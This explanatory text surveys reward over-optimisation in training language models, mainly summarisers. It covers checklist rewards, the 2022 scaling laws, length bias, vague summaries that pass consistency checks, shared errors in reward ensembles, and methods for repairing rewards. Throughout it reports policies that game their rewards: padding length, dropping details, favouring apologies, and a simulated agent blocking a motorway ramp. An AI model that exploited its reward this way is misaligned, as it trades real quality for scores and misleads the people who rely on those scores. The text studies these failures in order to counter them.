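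In *From General to Targeted Rewards*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested such checklists on long answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote 9,271 questions and about 17 yes/no checks for each. The model being trained wrote several answers to each question. Another language model then tried to complete the checks using each answer, and the share it got right was that answer's score. The team trained the model with DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

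After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a benchmark of human-written questions rose from 25.0% to 30.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 32.4% to 35.1%. Training with a language model's general quality score for each answer instead lowered the results to 23.4% and 25.7%. The benchmark uses the same kind of yes/no checks as the reward, which probably favours the checklist method.

Guo and colleagues used no human comparisons in this training and did not add the checklist to a learned reward. Because their baseline was an automatic judge, the results show that specific questions can give a better training signal than a general score, but not that checklists reduce the need for human labels.

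## How combined rewards fail under training, and attempts to repair them

A checklist, a consistency metric or a learned reward can rank ordinary summaries well and still be a poor target for training, because ranking tests use typical summaries while training searches for the highest-scoring ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that a reward must also be reliable "in the parts of the output space that optimization will actively seek out".

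Suppose one summary in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that the reward model scores above everything else, although readers hate it. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such a summary, so the error would barely affect the reward model's accuracy on a test of such pairs. But if a developer samples 1,000 summaries and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that it contains the phrase. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because each high reward for the phrase makes the policy more likely to write it again.

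An automatic criterion helps only if it gives such summaries a low score. Most experiments on this problem trained against only a learned reward or only an automatic one, so applying their results to combined rewards requires some inference.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao (not the Gao who designed APRIL), Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy is optimised for higher reward model scores. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. The team trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimised against them, and tracked the gold model's score.

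Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad \text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets the initial gain and β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty, sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Setting the slope to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β times that distance.

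With illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 148 candidates. The last column of the table shows a more robust reward model with β = 0.16.

| Candidates | KL divergence | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
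| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

Lowering β by a fifth moves the peak from 148 candidates to about 1,400. The team chose the best-of-n formula using real data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error alone cannot explain the decline. If a score is true quality plus independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0, then the expected quality of a summary with score s is

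$$s \times \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_e}$$

where V_q and V_e are the variances of the quality and the error. With equal variances, a score of 2 means an expected quality of 1. The score exaggerates the quality, but a higher score still means a better summary. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. In that data longer answers might always be better, so the model learns to prefer length even beyond the point where it stops helping.

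Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients followed a less clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely improved on the loss of 0.693 that guessing gives. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 gave 0.655, so the gain came from new comparisons rather than longer training.

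The threshold might not apply elsewhere. Gao and colleagues note that it contradicts some other results within OpenAI, and Gooding and Mansoor trained useful reward models for summaries on 2,000 human comparisons. If the threshold does apply, a developer with only a few hundred comparisons would get very little from a reward model that reads text, and an automatic criterion would have to supply nearly all the training signal.

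### Over-optimisation since 2022

Training directly on preference pairs does not avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. With a weak KL constraint, win rates peaked after a quarter of the training data and then fell. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well.

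With DPO, accuracy on preference pairs showed little or no relation to the quality of the summaries a model wrote. This finding adds to the doubts about small accuracy gains, such as those from labels generated by rules.

Recent work has found similar failures outside summarisation. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a chain of reasoning. Policies trained on these scores came close to the maximum reward while the accuracy of their answers stagnated. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

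### When longer outputs pass for better ones

A policy's average reward can rise even if its summaries of any given length don't improve. Suppose half of a policy's summaries are short and score 0, and the other half are long and score 1. If training makes 90% of them long, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though short summaries still score 0 and long ones still score 1.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) separated these effects in *A Long Way to Go* by comparing outputs of similar length before and after PPO training. They used Llama-7B on three datasets, none of which involves summarisation. WebGPT contains questions with human comparisons of the answers, Stack contains technical questions with preferences based on upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-generated preferences.

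They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where L is a target length. The table gives win rates against the starting model, as judged by language models simulating human annotators. The last column is for a baseline that sampled eight outputs from the starting model and kept the longest.

| Dataset | Reward gain not explained by length | Learned reward | Length reward | Longest of eight |
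|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

On WebGPT, a reward model trained on 19,600 human-labelled examples improved the policy hardly more than using word count as the reward did. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-trained model's answer but won less often, so the judges were not simply choosing the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty stopped the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to lengthen them by adding description. Without the penalty, the length-trained model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

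The same pattern appears in summarisation. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained summarisers on TL;DR with rewards learned from OpenAI's human comparisons. The preferred summaries in these comparisons were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but training roughly doubled the length of the policy's summaries.

Singhal and colleagues tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward, but on WebGPT and Stack, training then failed to raise the reward at all. On RLCD, the penalty shortened the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the model won only 44% of comparisons with the one trained without it. Rescaling the reward worked better on WebGPT, where answers shrank from 230 tokens to 128 and the win rate against ordinary training was 49%.

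Correcting the comparison data instead can remove useful information. When the team balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers were no more likely to win, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. A data-augmentation method reduced the correlation to 0.35 without losing accuracy.

A policy can also exploit qualities other than length. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO on TL;DR, over-optimisation continued and possibly became worse. In a combined reward, a length penalty would address padding but not other faults, such as copying or false details.

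### Vague summaries that satisfy a consistency check

A policy can satisfy a consistency metric by making fewer or vaguer claims. For example, "The library will close for repairs in March" is fully supported by the notice but omits the exact date and the six weeks.

Roit and colleagues, who used an entailment classifier to reward their policy, found this in some of the summaries they examined. Some changes simply left out a detail, but 13 of the 60 they studied replaced one with something broader. For example, astronauts who had "landed in Florida" in one version had "returned to Earth" in a later one, which the classifier accepted. The summaries did not copy long passages, although slightly more of their words came from the article.

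Eisenstein and colleagues repeated this kind of training with smaller models. Summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, so a summary of the library notice would leave out the facts that matter most.

Some vagueness may be harmless. XSum summaries are one sentence long, and Roit and colleagues' readers thought the shorter ones covered the important points better. But a policy can leave out more when summaries are meant to be longer, and in Ye and colleagues' experiment, the ChatGPT judge counted missing detail against summaries of Reddit posts.

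A stronger KL penalty keeps summaries closer to their original length, but it also keeps more of the original errors. When Roit and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.2 instead of 0.1, along with less random sampling, their summaries averaged 20.1 tokens instead of 17.7, but readers judged only 39% fully supported, compared with 57%. The penalty also depends on the starting model, and even the higher weight did not stop the smallest model from making its summaries too short. A checklist of important facts would address this fault directly, provided that the listed facts are the ones that matter.

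Prompted language models used as scorers can fail in a similar way. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories and used the same model with a grading prompt to score them. According to a much stronger model, the stories improved at first, then got worse within a few hundred training steps.

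### Errors that two rewards share

Adding a second reward corrects the first only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a reward model was trained on labels from people who liked copied sentences, so it gives the copied summary of the library notice 1.0, only 0.2 less than the plain one. A consistency metric gives the copied summary 1.0 but the plain one 0.7, because the plain one draws on several source sentences at once. Adding the two scores puts the copied summary ahead by 0.1, because both scores are biased towards copying.

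The same applies to an ensemble, which averages several reward models. If m models have errors of equal variance V, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$V \times \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

With five models, this is 0.2V if the errors are independent and 0.6V if ρ = 0.5. If ρ = 1, averaging achieves nothing.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how independent they could make reward models without collecting more comparisons. They trained five language models from scratch with different random starts and data samples, then turned each into five reward models. An ensemble could therefore combine reward models built from the same language model or from different ones. The table gives TL;DR results for selecting the best of up to 64 summaries, judged by a larger reward model.

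| Reward used for selection | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five sharing a language model | 87.3% |
| Five from different language models | 90.0% |

Using different language models helped more, but each had to be trained from scratch, which is expensive. All five still shared some errors. After reinforcement learning with the average of their scores, TL;DR summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of characters they shared, in order, with the post, even though the comparisons had favoured copying only slightly.

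A more conservative ensemble subtracts the standard deviation of its members' scores from their mean, so that disagreement lowers the reward. This works if one model gives a bad summary 3 and the other four give it 0. If all five give it 1.5, the standard deviation is zero and the bad summary keeps its full score. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles often underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, which is where optimisation moves the policy.

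Shared errors can also hide the failure from evaluators. The larger reward model used as the judge was trained on the same human comparisons. A prompted PaLM 2 model, which was not trained on them, detected more cases in which further training made the outputs worse. This is a reason to doubt tests that judge the final summaries with a reward model trained on the same data or a metric of the same type as the reward.

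No experiment here directly tested a criterion and a learned reward that share an error. A metric based on different evidence, such as entailment, may well fail differently from a preference model, but a developer would need to check this on the trained policy's outputs.

### A correlation that holds only at the start

Whether a reward is useful depends on the outputs the policy currently produces. Ye and Benton give an approximation for one small training step:

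$$\Delta Q \approx \eta \; \text{average of } \big[q(x,y)\,A(x,y)\big]$$

Here q is true quality, η is the step size, and A is an output's reward minus the average reward of outputs for the same source text. Quality rises if outputs with above-average rewards also tend to be better.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write each of the three summaries of the library notice. Their true qualities are 1 for the plain one, 0.5 for the copied one and 0 for the false one, and their learned scores are 1.2, 0.4 and 1.5, respectively. The criterion is again the share of supported claims, with weight α.

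| Reward | Plain | Copied | False | Average of q × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score only | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.50 | −0.05 |
| With α = 1 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 2.17 | +0.01 |
| With α = 2 | 3.20 | 2.40 | 2.83 | +0.06 |

Training on the learned score alone would make the policy worse, but adding the consistency term would make it better. This calculation applies only to these three summaries in these proportions. Once the policy starts writing other summaries, the average can become negative again even though neither reward has changed.

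The loss of agreement occurs in real training. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models had nearly the same accuracy on existing TL;DR comparisons, but as reinforcement learning changed the policy, their rankings of its summaries increasingly diverged, especially with a weak KL penalty. Automatic criteria can become less useful in the same way, as ROUGE did on OpenAI's Reddit summaries.

Quality can also fall while the correlation between the two scores is still positive, as it did in some of Ye and Benton's runs. Measuring the correlation reliably took around 1,000 graded outputs, more than the total number of comparisons in the Flipkart project.

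The KL penalty is the usual protection, but it mainly limits how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues found that at a given KL divergence the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training earlier. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. A developer still has to work out when to stop, which requires human judgements of the current outputs or a trustworthy substitute.

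Fresh comparisons deal with the cause more directly, because the reward model learns from the outputs it now has to score. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, and α and β stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, again only for illustration, a single reward model reaches its highest gold score, 0.90, at d = 4.5. Covering the same distance in two stages adds 0.62, a third stage adds a further 0.36, and a fourth adds 0.26. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

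The formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, which might not be true when there are few labels. Splitting 6,000 comparisons into four separate batches would leave 1,500 per stage, below the 2,000 at which the 2022 reward models began to learn. Keeping the old comparisons, as OpenAI did for its Reddit summariser, reduces the problem but gives the new outputs less weight. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead lets the reward model adapt to changes in the policy's internal representations during training.

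### Updating a scorer from written feedback

A written criticism can give much more information than a choice between two outputs. Ye and Benton used written criticisms to repair a scorer with fewer expert judgements. They trained a policy until it over-optimised the scorer, collected written feedback on the policy's current outputs, updated the scorer and continued training.

They tested this on two tasks, neither of them summarisation:

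- Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, with 500 prompts for training and 150 for evaluation.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the opening experiment of an AI alignment research project, with about 300 proposals for training and 60 for evaluation.

In each case, the scorer was based on the same model as the policy. Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Opus 4.5 for plans, both stronger models, stood in for the human expert. They wrote a detailed assessment of each output and scored it.

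To find the best achievable result, the team trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of that improvement each method that needed fewer expert scores recovered. Training on the unrepaired scorer recovered 8% for stories and 39% for plans, even with the expert's help in choosing the best point to stop.

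One repair method changed only the scorer's prompt. In each round, the expert model wrote new grading rules based on ten outputs and the feedback on them. For stories, the team generated 20 versions and kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's on 800 other outputs. They trained for 50 steps at a time and had the expert grade 100 outputs to check whether quality had started to fall.

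This method reached 35% on stories with about 3,000 graded outputs over four rounds. Most of those outputs were used to check for over-optimisation and choose between prompts, while each set of rules needed only ten. Almost all the improvement came from the first repair. On plans, the method also reached about 35%, no better than the unrepaired scorer.

The other method fine-tuned the scorer to reproduce the expert's written assessment and score. The table shows how many outputs the expert graded before training and in each later round.

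| Task | Graded at the start | Added each round | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100% |

The team reports needing up to 20 times fewer graded outputs than direct training on the expert's scores to get 80% of the improvement on stories, and 10 times fewer to get the full improvement on plans. The written feedback was essential, since a story scorer trained only on the expert's numerical scores, with as much data as the largest run, was over-optimised within 200 steps in every round. In a separate test, leaving out the numerical scores and keeping the written feedback did no harm.

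Choosing which outputs to send to the expert made little difference when the team updated the scorer through its prompt. Outputs on which the scorer was uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, were no more useful than random ones.

The savings look large because they are measured against having an expert grade 100,000 outputs, which few developers would do. Ye and Benton also did not compare written feedback with the same number of ordinary preference comparisons. A person would need 500 hours to write even 3,000 assessments at ten minutes each. Human experts might also disagree with one another more than a single language model disagrees with itself. Each method had only one or two runs, and repeated runs could differ considerably.

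Feedback on a summary such as "this leaves out how long the closure lasts" identifies a fault that the reward model would have to infer from a preference alone. After a few such comments, the scorer could learn to check for missing durations. This makes the approach promising for combined rewards, but it would need testing with human readers.

### Using comparisons to correct a hand-written reward

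*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes preference-based reward repair, which keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction to it. The repaired reward is h + g, where h is the original reward and g is a neural network trained on comparisons. APRIL also added a learned score to a hand-written one, but the new method differs in which outputs it compares and how it limits the correction.

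In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward and compares the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older system. This directs the comparisons to whatever the policy has learned to exploit. Written for summaries, the loss for the correction is

$$L_{\text{BT}}(h+g) + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(y_w)^2 + g(y_l)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(y_w)^2\big]$$

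L_BT is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second term discourages any correction on pairs that h already ranks correctly. The third discourages raising the preferred output's score on pairs that h ranks incorrectly.

Suppose h is ROUGE-1, which gives the false summary of the library notice 0.86 and the plain one 0.46, and a reader prefers the plain one. Adding 0.5 to the plain summary's score or subtracting 0.5 from the false one's would rank the plain summary first. The third term penalises the addition by 0.25λ₂ but does not penalise the subtraction, so training lowers the false summary's score. This suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, a common cause of over-optimisation. The two weights shrink over time, so the comparisons can eventually override the assumption that h's scores are too high rather than too low.

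Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks, none of which involved text. In one, the hand-written reward was the average speed of traffic on a motorway. The policy learned to make self-driving cars block the entrance ramp, which kept other vehicles off the motorway and the average speed high.

After two repairs, the method did much better than all the alternatives on three tasks and as well as ordinary preference learning on the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat the alternatives on every task. The alternatives included learning the whole reward from comparisons and learning a correction without the two extra terms. Both the choice of comparisons and the extra terms contributed to the result. The method worked even when the reference policy was random, but on an insulin-control task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the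 policy worse.

A program made all the comparisons using the true reward, and each result averages only three runs. The team also studied cases where no good reference policy was available, but a summariser usually starts from a competent model, and a KL penalty can keep it close to that model.

The correction g saves comparisons only if it is simpler to learn than the whole reward. That is plausible in the motorway example, where the policy exploits one specific behaviour. Correcting ROUGE would be harder, because g would have to detect that "six months" contradicts the notice. Learning to detect such contradictions in general could take as many comparisons as training an ordinary reward model. If the hand-written reward already checked facts and was wrong only about how much detail readers want, g would have much less to learn.
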